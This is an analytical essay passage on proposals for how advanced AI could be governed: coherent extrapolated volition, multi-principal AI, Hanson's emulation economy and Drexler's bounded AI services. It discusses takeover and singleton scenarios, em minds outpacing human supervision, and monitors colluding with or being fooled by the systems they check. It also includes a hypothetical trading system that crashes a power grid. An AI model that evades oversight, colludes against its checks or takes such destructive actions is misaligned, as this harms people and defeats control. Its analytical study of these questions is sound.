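
Under CEV, the AI studies billions of minds, works out one set of conclusions and acts on them, without taking orders from any living person. There is one AI and in effect one principal, an idealised humanity that exists only as the result of a calculation. In a mailing-list post of June 2004, Yudkowsky went further and said that the function representing what humanity wants would also decide what the AI's own code should be, rather than being something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy.

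People's wishes can still conflict under coherent extrapolated volition, and the procedure must handle those conflicts. Maria wanted to spend $900 on flights, and Tomas wanted to spend the same money on a roofer. If both would agree to put the roof first once they knew it was about to leak, the AI can pay the roofer. If Maria, fully informed and after thinking it over, would still put her sister first, the AI must either leave the decision to the couple or weigh one wish against the other. Either way, the designers have already influenced the outcome by choosing how far to extrapolate, how to weigh wishes and how much agreement to require.

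Yudkowsky considered having the AI serve each person's volition separately, but rejected this as a starting point because it would be irreversible. A collective procedure could later give everyone their own domain, if that is what people would want. Starting with individual volitions would leave no way to rewrite the rules for how they deal with one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try.

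One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, a libertarian, objected that the collective version of extrapolated volition could coerce minorities. Yudkowsky agreed that it could. He refused to write in a bill of rights because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He also guessed that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Who counts, and for how much

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volition of the people alive when the AI starts. Bostrom asked whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future generations, animals and digital minds. One answer is to begin with living adults and use their extrapolated volition to determine whether to include others. Bostrom warned that under this approach, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds if the AI acts only on broad agreement.

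Arbital defends starting with everyone alive partly on political grounds, because living people, unlike the dead, can withdraw their support if the programmers leave them out. Arbital also includes young children and isolated tribes, because ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting world seems especially unfair.

The number of people might also change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked what would happen if a villain added trillions of copies of himself to the population.

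Arbital suggests weighing wishes by a kind of bargaining, in which each person has limited influence and uses it on what matters most to them. A few people who cared strongly about animals could then protect them, because hardly anyone else would use much influence to hurt them. But the result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious flaw in one version, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if there is no deal. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and the rest would create a heaven. If we value heaven at 1, hell at −100 and an empty future at 0, the random dictator gives everyone else an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. An empty future would be better for them, so the 1% could demand almost the entire future in return for not causing harm. Yudkowsky accepted in 2023 that this was reason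 enough to reject that version.

A reader commenting on Arbital's page doubted that equal weights would keep the peace. The reader listed rival schemes, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived, and thought none so obvious that people would stop arguing. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in building the AI. The reader argued that a more natural way to prevent conflict would be to give each of them enough influence that they had no reason to break away. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's argument about peace, because people with the power to stop a project may not accept the same share as everyone else.

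### Who decides to run it

Somebody must start even a perfectly impartial procedure. Yudkowsky accepted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices would have large effects. He thought the programmers might need a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could stop the AI before its final launch but could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves. If they rejected one result, they could try another kind of extrapolation, but he would allow only about three tries in all.

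The judge might stop something good merely because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky noted that an American of 1800 would have found much of modern America horrifying. But if nobody checks the outcome, an error in the program could go unnoticed until it is too late.

He was also worried that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation. In his 2004 example, 80% of humanity would vote for a rule letting anyone create and torture conscious beings on their own computers. Arbital's later version adds a check by the people who contributed to the project:

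- The AI works out what everyone alive would want.
- It then works out what the contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets this second volition approve or reject the first.
- After a rejection, it repeats the calculation for everyone, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would use unchecked power without caring about others.
- The contributors' volition judges the new result, and if it rejects that too, the AI shuts down.

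This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Humanity is then no longer the AI's only principal, and people have a reason to fight over who counts as a contributor. Bostrom had already noted two other reasons for conflict. A group might try to keep others out of the extrapolation, or might believe that a rival's version of CEV would not work.

Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. It recommends first building a limited AI for specific tasks, and proposes CEV as a goal people could agree on for a second AI. Whoever controls the first AI would therefore have to keep that agreement even though they might have the power to break it.

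### Objections from 2024 to 2026

An older objection is that blending the world's moral codes would produce something nobody liked. Bostrom replied that people with different favourite dishes can still agree that food should not be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. Some recent critics doubt that humanity has a shared underlying goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats CEV as perhaps the purest expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help us find, and considers that idea not very useful. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) acknowledges that careful versions of CEV use uncertainty about the answer to make the AI more cautious, but objects that they still rank an idealised state above the messy preferences people express now.

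That is a fair description of how the AI would behave. But Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for us to discover, and he wrote that CEV would have no moral authority over people who disagreed with it. This may not reassure them, because an AI with the power to overrule them could do so without moral authority.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define one fixed target for AI. It separates the problems of choosing a target, finding out what people want, and keeping up as the target changes. CEV would leave much of the last two to the AI, but the programmers must still choose whose wishes to extrapolate and what counts as an improvement.

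*Position* (2026) proposes a compromise. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, it favours idealised wishes over actual ones, but it adds a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive us, but an AI held to this standard would not. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid having anyone choose such a standard, but the paper argues that almost any set of goals needs these four things to succeed.

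*Positive Alignment* (2026) names CEV as a forerunner of its own project, AI that helps people flourish, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky asked what a single superintelligence should do with the future, while *Positive Alignment* starts from many actors pursuing many goals and so drops the idea of humanity as one principal.

People have begun to use the term for individuals too. According to LessWrong's entry on CEV, it often means what an idealised version of one person would want. The entry lists a post from April 2026 called *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. If that title is right, the choice of whose volition the AI extrapolates matters less, and people have less reason to fight over it.

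### Two principals who disagree about the weather

Living people who share an AI often have different beliefs, though their extrapolated selves might all share the AI's knowledge. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, examined how such an AI should divide its efforts. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests giving each person a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum of their utilities, numbers that express how much each person values an outcome. Critch and Russell wanted a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning that no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, judged by each person's own beliefs. They proved that fixed weights are enough when people share beliefs but can fail when their beliefs differ.

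Their example uses a cake of unknown colour, but the same numbers work for rain. Suppose Maria and Tomas share a household robot, and on Friday they must agree how to split its time between them on Saturday. Each values having it all day at 30, half the day at 20 and not at all at 0, whatever the weather. Maria thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and Tomas thinks it is 0.1.

If they split the day, each gets 20. But they could agree that Maria gets the robot all day if it rains and Tomas gets it all day if it stays dry. Maria is 90% sure it will rain and Tomas is 90% sure it will stay dry, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan and prefers it to splitting the day.

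To carry out the plan, the robot starts by giving Maria and Tomas a weight of 0.5 each. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. After rain, Maria's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Tomas's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows the weighted sum for each choice after rain.

| The robot's choice | Weights fixed at 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
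|---|---|---|
| All day for Maria | 15 | 27 |
| Half a day each | 20 | 20 |
| All day for Tomas | 15 | 3 |

With equal fixed weights, the robot always splits the day, so Maria and Tomas both expect less than they could have had. Other fixed weights don't help, because if Maria's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole day even when it is dry, and if it is below one third, Tomas gets the whole day even when it rains.

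If both keep the same beliefs and it rains again on Sunday, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. If Sunday is dry, they return to 0.5 each. Maria gains influence after rain because both accepted what amounts to a bet, even though her wishes are no more important than before. The new weights apply to all the robot's later decisions, even those unrelated to the weather. An AI that treated the couple as one principal with fixed priorities would therefore follow a plan that both had reason to reject in advance.

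The result assumes that Maria and Tomas know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. It also ignores any later attempt to regain control of the robot. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually stay around after the AI starts work, and that such a contract helps only if both sides still honour it after the bets are settled.

If extrapolation gave everyone the same beliefs, CEV could use fixed weights. But people have to agree to CEV before it runs, while their beliefs still differ. Bostrom's Taliban member and humanist each accept it because they expect to win, which is much the same reason Maria and Tomas accept their plan. At least one of them is mistaken and will have a reason to back out after seeing the result.

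Critch wrote the paper mainly to help prevent an arms race. If two countries cannot agree on what a shared AI should do, each may rush to build its own, leaving less time to make it safe. A plan that each country expects to benefit from, based on its own predictions, could make sharing more attractive, provided that the country whose predictions turn out worse does not then build a separate AI.

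## The case that many competitors will persist: emulation economies

An agreement about what a shared AI should do matters most if only one AI will be worth sharing. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against a sudden takeoff in the 2008 debate, expected vast numbers of artificial minds to compete for work, with nobody in overall charge. He has been developing this scenario since 1994. He starts by assuming that the first machines able to replace human workers will be copies of human workers.

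### Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) proposed copying a person's brain onto a computer without necessarily understanding how the brain produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Engineers would learn how small units such as brain cells respond to signals, scan one person's brain to record its cells and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would talk, work and argue as the person did. Hanson called it an upload, and later an emulation, or "em".

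Hanson had done AI research for nine years and thought that designing a mind from scratch would take much longer. In a later interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said he had asked many veteran researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. They typically answered that they had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, which at a steady pace would leave two to four centuries to go. AI has since advanced far faster than that without brain scans, so ems now look unlikely to come first. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that a factory can copy, whether or not it is made from a brain scan.

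### Why copying pushes wages down

Hanson's 1994 example was a contract lawyer. Call her Ruth, and suppose, using invented figures, that human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a computer that can run an emulation of her costs $10,000 a year to rent. A copy of Ruth needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. If Ruth thinks the copy would have a life worth living, a lender can pay for its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages.

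Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls. Suppose clients spend a fixed $100 billion a year on contract work. They can employ a million lawyers at $100,000 each, two million at $50,000, or ten million at $10,000. Making another copy is profitable as long as the wage is above the $10,000 cost of the hardware, so copying continues until the wage is close to that cost. Economists call supply elastic when a small rise in price brings a large rise in quantity. The supply of human lawyers is not very elastic, because each one takes decades to raise and train, but copying makes the supply of labour almost perfectly elastic.

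Ruth might refuse to make copies that would earn less than $40,000. But if another upload, Sam, thinks life on $11,000 is worth living, Sam's copies can fill the whole market. Hanson concluded that wages would quickly fall to nearly the lowest that any one suitable upload would accept, as long as there were too many willing uploads to collude on wages. Most contract lawyers might then be copies of a single person. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who value life even when it is hard.

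If no em knows the job yet, somebody has to pay for training. Suppose it costs $1 million and the trained copies work for ten years. Ignoring interest, each copy must earn at least this much a year:

| Copies made | Hardware | Share of training | Lowest wage that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
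| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.10 | $10,000.10 |

The formula Hanson gave io9 adds a third part to the wage, an extra payoff large enough to make two productive ems compete for the job. Without a competitor, a trained em could charge just under the human wage. But in a large market, creating a competitor costs little per copy. If a second em expects to supply five million of the ten million lawyers, each copy needs to earn only two cents a year above the cost of hardware to recover the $1 million over ten years. In practice it would want a larger margin, because the two ems might undercut each other. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that nearly all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers had scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

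Human lawyers now have to match the ems' price, but they can't live on a wage of $11,000 if food and rent cost $20,000 a year. Hanson expected janitors and other physical workers to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early ems would lack good bodies.

Hanson argued that a country with a minimum wage would lose business to countries without one, and that employers would run hidden copies. In *The Age of Em* he accepted that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thought this would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. His forecast of low wages therefore assumes that no singleton can inspect every computer.

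Some recent economic models that do not involve ems reach similar conclusions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, a worker's wage converges to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek are less definite. They conclude that fully automating production would greatly reduce labour's share of income but could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are.

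### An economy that doubles every month

Copying workers would also speed up growth. At present, an employer usually gains less from a worker's second machine than from the first, and new workers take about twenty years to grow up. Hanson explained in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that factories could make ems as fast as they make the machines that ems operate. The economy could then grow by making more of both, without waiting for inventions, until it ran short of land or raw materials.

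In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson put the idea into a standard growth model. Output is *Y* = *AL*<sup>α</sup>*K*<sup>β</sup>*M*<sup>γ</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. While computers are too expensive to replace people, *L* consists of humans only, and wages rise with output per person. When computers become cheap enough, investors buy machine workers, which count towards *L*, until a dollar spent on a machine worker earns the same as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers.

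Hanson chose cautious values, with α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02 and computer prices halving every two years. In the model, output doubles every 16 years before machine workers arrive. Afterwards, it doubles every 18 months, while wages halve every two years. If people insist on having humans do certain jobs, and those jobs keep labour's exponent at 0.05, output instead doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it.

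*The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month. Hanson gave two reasons, which Bryan Caplan, a friend and fellow economist, quoted in a list of ten objections on Econlib. One is that some 3D printers can make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The other reason is that growth has sped up sharply twice before. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years recently, so growth became about 250 times faster and then about 67 times faster. Another change of that size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson admitted this was only a weak clue.

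Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He thought that something as simple as zoning could prevent it, and that humans, working at human speed, would have to do any essential job that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry began, and would have been wrong. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome obstacles ever faster. His answer is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, since a shortage of electricity or building permits could slow everything else. But wages could still fall in a slower economy, as they do in Hanson's cautious model.

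The rest of Hanson's baseline follows from cheap copying and intense competition. Most wages go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Clan members trust each other more than relatives do today, so clans invest, negotiate and accept legal liability as units. A typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a human and works in a virtual office in one of a few dense, hot cities. Most ems exist only to do a short task, and then end or retire to a slower computer. The whole era might last a year or two for humans, but a thousand years or more for ems. Nobody rules the whole economy, though coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of particular cities and firms.

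### Humans as retirees

Humans can no longer live on wages in this world, but at the start they own everything. If a family has $10,000 in shares that keep pace with an economy doubling every month, the shares are worth about $41 million after a year. A family with no assets still has nothing, and may or may not receive charity. Hanson was already advising people in 1994 to trade some of their future wages for other assets. He also suggested taxing uploads and giving the money to people who lost out, which he thought better than banning copying, though he noted that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

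The ems would greatly outnumber the humans and might take their property. Hanson compared this to short people deciding to kill all the tall people tonight. He said they don't because blond people might be the next target and because some of their best friends are tall. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) made a closer comparison to retirees, who produce little and own a lot. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten institutions that everybody relies on. Humans would have the same protection if ems used the same courts, banks and contracts. Hanson therefore advised governments to let ems live and trade among humans, and warned against banishing them or treating them as property.

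Caplan had agreed in an earlier post on Econlib that machines would earn only enough to subsist while humans lived well. But he thought the comparison with retirees failed because ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a hundred generations would be about 40% (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>).

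Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the first year or two. After a public debate with Hanson, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. The risk might fall, because Hanson expected humans to own a shrinking share of total wealth, which would make robbing them less worthwhile. Even so, a risk near 30% seriously weakens a forecast of comfortable retirement.

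### Free workers or slaves

Caplan did not expect a revolt himself, because he thought most ems would be docile slaves. Caplan (2016) argued that people and courts would not regard ems as human, and that humans would decide whom to copy. Past slave owners often did not know how much a slave could produce, so harsh punishment for missing a quota could cost them good workers. An em's owner could test a few dozen copies under threat of death, find out exactly what they could do, and then punish any other copy that did less. Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious, and he considered this a great outcome if they were not.

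The disagreement affects how many controllers an em economy has, because free ems can each decide whom to work for, while a single owner might direct a million enslaved ones.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected good treatment, unless someone killed people for their brains. He also reviewed the economics of slavery in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, noting that owners had relied most on pain and close control for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. They had allowed more freedom, and sometimes pay, where a job needed judgement or a slave could easily sabotage it. He expected most em jobs to be complex, so he thought strict slavery would be inefficient for them.

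Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out errors in Hanson's review. Hanson had written, for instance, that about 10% of people in the American South were slaves, but the 1860 census found that about a third of people in the slave states were enslaved. Caplan also had a counterexample to the claim about complex work. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution and could not leave, yet they built a bomb quickly. One successful project shows that terror can work in some skilled jobs, though not that it works better than pay in most of them.

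Low wages might protect ems from being stolen. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined ems that cost $10 a year to create and earn $100. Anyone who could hide a stolen copy would gain $90 a year by making it work for nothing. At a wage of $11, the gain would be $1, and guarding the copy could easily cost more than that.

Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, doubted that humans could supervise ems at all. If ems run a thousand times as fast as humans and their owner checks on them once a day, they experience nearly three years between checks. He thought a firm under close human control would be too slow to compete with one whose em managers could make their own decisions. If he was right, competition would gradually transfer control to ems even if the law treated them as property.

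### Bostrom and the working horses

Bostrom used much of the same economics in the multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*, but drew darker conclusions. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles quotes Bostrom's comparison between human workers and horses. Ploughs and carriages made horses more productive, but tractors and cars later replaced the horses, and owners sold many of them to meatpackers. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

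Unlike horses, many humans own shares or land. According to Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom argued that if machines can cheaply replace people, regulation is light and property is secure, owners of capital will receive all the income. People who own some will become very rich, and the rest will depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom told Miles that competition from digital minds could push wages below what a human needs, and that humans unable to support themselves by working would then most likely die out. If social institutions somehow held, some humans could make immense profits from their capital. Hanson treated that outcome as a reasonable hope, while Bostrom gave more weight to the chance that it would not happen.

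The guide also presents the economist Tyler Cowen's more cheerful view that smart machines would always complement some human work. His example was a doctor who mainly listens to patients, encourages them and keeps them company, which he thought rich people would pay well for. Grace replied that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run. Cowen could still be right about jobs in which customers want a human, as in the version of Hanson's model where wages keep rising.

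Human owners could also become poor by having too many children. If everyone receives resources from a common pool at birth, the people who reproduce most come to dominate the population, which grows until resources run short. Bostrom noted that parents could prevent this by paying for their own children. He also described a future in which most humans were "idle rentiers" living meagrely on savings or state support, surrounded by medicines and virtual worlds they could not afford. Grace thought this unlikely, and argued in *Superintelligence 18* that people with some capital would do well unless others took it or the human population grew enormously.

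Bostrom's bleakest possibility concerns the machine minds, which might far outnumber humans. Employers would find it convenient to copy a mind for one task and then switch it off, and they might select minds that liked being treated almost as slaves. In the long run, competition might produce the outcome he had feared in 2004, a rich economy with no one conscious to benefit from it.

Hanson expected ems to keep the deepest human traits longest, especially those that support social life. He also argued that most ems would find their lives worth living, since productive people tend to be happier. When a reader of Grace's guide objected that ems indifferent to comfort would outcompete the others, Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without distracting anyone from work. His disagreement with Bostrom is partly about timing. Hanson was describing a short era in which nobody understands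 brains well enough to redesign them, while the danger Bostrom described grows once engineers can remove traits that aren't economically useful.

### When copies act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would also favour much larger agents. He called these superorganisms, meaning groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker ants do for their colony.

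An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day. As Hanson pointed out to io9, a copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs only a third as much per hour of work. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, ems who refuse to end after the working day may be unable to afford the hardware they run on. A superorganism could save even more by storing an em at its most alert and starting a fresh copy for every short task. It could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest.

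Shulman thought the market would need only a few suitable people who didn't mind being deleted, though most people would hate the idea. Some might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country.

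Copies could develop different loyalties as their experiences diverged. A superorganism could prevent this by replacing each copy with a new one from the same saved state, but the replacement would lack whatever the old copy had learned. Hanson noted in a comment on Caplan's first post that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. Shulman proposed saving a new version after it had learned what the task required. This would work better for a batch of similar tasks than for a job that keeps changing.

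Shared aims would also matter in war. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each have a 90% chance of dying. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies, using captured resources to build the hardware, so it would have less reason to hold back. A government could fill its army and police with copies of one trusted person and assign an inspector to every resident. Shulman thought this could enforce a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

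### From many powers back to one

Hanson's growth rates make it easier for one power to pull ahead. If a country's economy doubles every month and its rival starts a year later, the first economy will have grown about 4,100-fold by the time the rival starts. Shulman thought that a country that allowed superorganisms might gain such a lead over countries that banned them, and might then be able to disarm them. As with Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, countries that expected this might drop their bans even if they disliked superorganisms.

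Powers could also unite by agreement. Suppose two states want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither trusts the other or wants foreign inspectors to learn its secrets. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Any member could warn the world about a violation, but the team could send only short, public messages. After an inspection, each member would return to an earlier saved state, forgetting what it had seen. Extending these arrangements to every major power could create a singleton without conquest. The powers would have a strong reason to do this, because unchecked competition could force them to make risky changes to their own minds to keep up.

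Bostrom ended his multipolar chapter with ways a singleton might form after machine intelligence had arrived. Organisations usually become harder to manage as they grow, partly because their members have aims of their own. Groups of copies with the same aims would have less of this problem, so they could grow much larger. Rival powers might also sign a treaty and build a superintelligent machine to enforce it, but they would first have to know how to make the machine do only that.

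He also considered a second transition, in which an em economy invents a superintelligence not based on any human brain. A fast takeoff at that point could give one project a decisive lead even if the arrival of ems had not. Hanson expected the em economy to double many times before AI software reached human level, and thought such software would then be very unlikely to grow explosively in one small place and take over the world. If the economy doubled every month, however, twelve doublings would take only a year.

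Ems who wanted to unite might be slow to do so, and Shulman warned that competition could give them quite inhuman values in the meantime. He suggested selecting and testing the earliest ems for benevolence, since their copies might eventually make up the singleton.

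## The case for many bounded services instead of one agent

Each of Hanson's ems is a whole person, who can learn almost any job and may have aims that differ from an employer's. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether machines need to be whole minds to do all our work. Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. His alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), is a growing collection of programs that each do a limited job for somebody. Together they could do anything a general AI could do, but none would need to be a general agent with plans of its own.

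### What makes a service bounded

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be a person or another program, so a translation service might be the client of a dictionary service. A bounded service delivers a limited result using limited time and resources. One of his main examples is Google's translation system, whose task ends once it has translated the sentence it was given.

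More knowledge would make a bounded service better without widening its task. A perfect translation system would need knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives, but it would still only translate text.

Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to stay switched on, gather resources and make itself smarter, since these help with nearly every goal. Drexler agreed, but only for goals without limits. He recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess computers. But if the machine has thirty seconds and one processor for each move, it gains nothing by trying to take over the world first. Bostrom also held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and Drexler pointed out that this means great intelligence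 can go with small goals.

Drexler thought that pressure to make systems efficient would also help. If developers penalise a system during training for wasting computation and causing unwanted side effects, they push it to drop any planning its task doesn't need. Its parts, as he put it, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Similarly, a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because its builders left out everything that doesn't help it go fast.

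This works only if the developers set limits and penalties. Drexler described what might happen if they didn't. Someone could give a system access to the internet and train it to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet that a company's shares will fall, and then crash a power grid to make sure they do.

### Improvement without a self-improving system

In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, an AI rewrites its own program. Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research, with no obvious limit, but he didn't think any program had to rewrite itself. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research, including inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, building tests and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a program that can do everything. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to find better network designs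 and training algorithms.

Suppose one round of research takes 100 days, with 60 spent running tests, 30 writing code and 10 deciding what to try next. If specialised tools make the first two jobs ten times as fast, the round takes 6 + 3 + 10 = 19 days. One result is a better tool for writing code, which the researchers install for the next round. The collection of tools is then better at AI research, although no tool modifies itself or otherwise changes while in use.

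In this example, more than half the time now goes to deciding what to try, so the loop can't go much faster until AI does some of the deciding. Drexler expected research to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that even partial automation could speed it up greatly.

Self-driving cars illustrate how learning can be separate from doing. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, something that happens to a single car once in 274 years happens somewhere in the fleet once a day on average. The cars send their records to a central developer, who trains a new version of the software, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. Drexler thought the advantages over letting each car learn for itself were so large that most advanced AI agents would probably learn the same way.

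He also doubted that human oversight would slow research down much. People can take part in the research, set its objectives or watch for danger, and the research has to wait for them only when they take part. Products that act in the world would need more human attention, but he regarded that as part of making something people want.

### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler expected AI systems to divide work the way a company's employees do. A chemical company can build a factory even if none of its employees understands organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customers equally well. These subjects have little in common, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, and one system would gain little from learning them all.

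The collection is general because it includes a service for developing new services. Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS in effect means the same as the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something that CAIS could not must therefore either misunderstand the model or doubt that it would work.

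This makes his claim partly true by definition. But we can't settle from the definition whether coordinating many narrow systems would be cheaper or work better than building a single broad one.

### Following one request

Suppose the roofer Tomas hired wants a program that estimates the cost of a repair from photographs. He describes it to a conversational service, which asks whether the estimate should include scaffolding and how accurate it has to be. Another service turns his answers into a technical specification, which might require nine out of ten estimates to be within 10% of the final bill.

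A matching service then looks for existing services that could do part of the job. Drexler suggested describing each task and service by a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In an example with two numbers per vector, the roofer's request might be (0.8, 0.6), a service that finds cracks in bridges (0.6, 0.8), and a French translator (−0.6, 0.8). These vectors all have length 1, so multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the bridge service and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the translator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. The online retailer Alibaba was already using such a method to recommend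 products from a catalogue of billions.

The bridge service can find cracks but hasn't been trained on slipped slates, so a development service trains a new component on photographs and bills from the roofer's past jobs. If no known training method works, the request goes to a research service that looks for new ones, which costs more and takes longer. Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering the space of possible tasks, with broader, slower services behind them to handle any task the tiles leave uncovered.

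A design service puts the components together in several ways, and other services test the results. One runs them on blurred photographs. Another predicts what people would object to, and flags that the program keeps pictures taken through bedroom windows. The roofer then chooses between a quick, cheap version and a slower, more accurate one. Once he starts using it, the final bills go back to the developers, who use them to improve the next version.

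The finished program estimates the cost of roof repairs and can't build other programs. The service that trained it had a deadline and a budget, and the service that coordinated the work also had a limited job. The roofer gets a new ability without anyone building an agent that could run his whole business.

### Why separate systems might be safer

If a single agent had done all this, its aims could have affected how it understood the request, designed the program, tested it and described it to the roofer. An agent with a hidden aim would have been checking its own work. In the collection, different systems with different training do these jobs, and each receives only the information it needs.

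This separation gives people several ways to keep control. A system can't use or pass on information it never received. Developers can test a component by itself, without worrying that a larger agent is behaving well because it expects a test. They can also monitor which services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production could consult a service on preparing food without raising concern, but a request for help making neurotoxins could set off a warning.

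These checks would fail if the systems doing the checking colluded with the systems they were checking. Drexler argued that developers can prevent this by using many systems with different training and opposing tasks, giving them no memory of earlier cases, and telling them little about each other. Developers can also design the checks so that a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

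For example, suppose ten critics examine a plan with a hidden danger, and each has an even chance of staying silent about it. The chance that all ten stay silent is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%, if they are independent, but 50% if they are identical copies that always respond alike. Adding critics therefore helps only if they differ.

Some people worry that superintelligent systems would work out that others like them exist and would all decide to cooperate, even without communicating. Drexler replied that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that different systems exist, some of them tasked with exposing deception, and would conclude that a conspiracy was too risky. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about conspiracies, but systems can also fail together without cooperating, because they share a blind spot.

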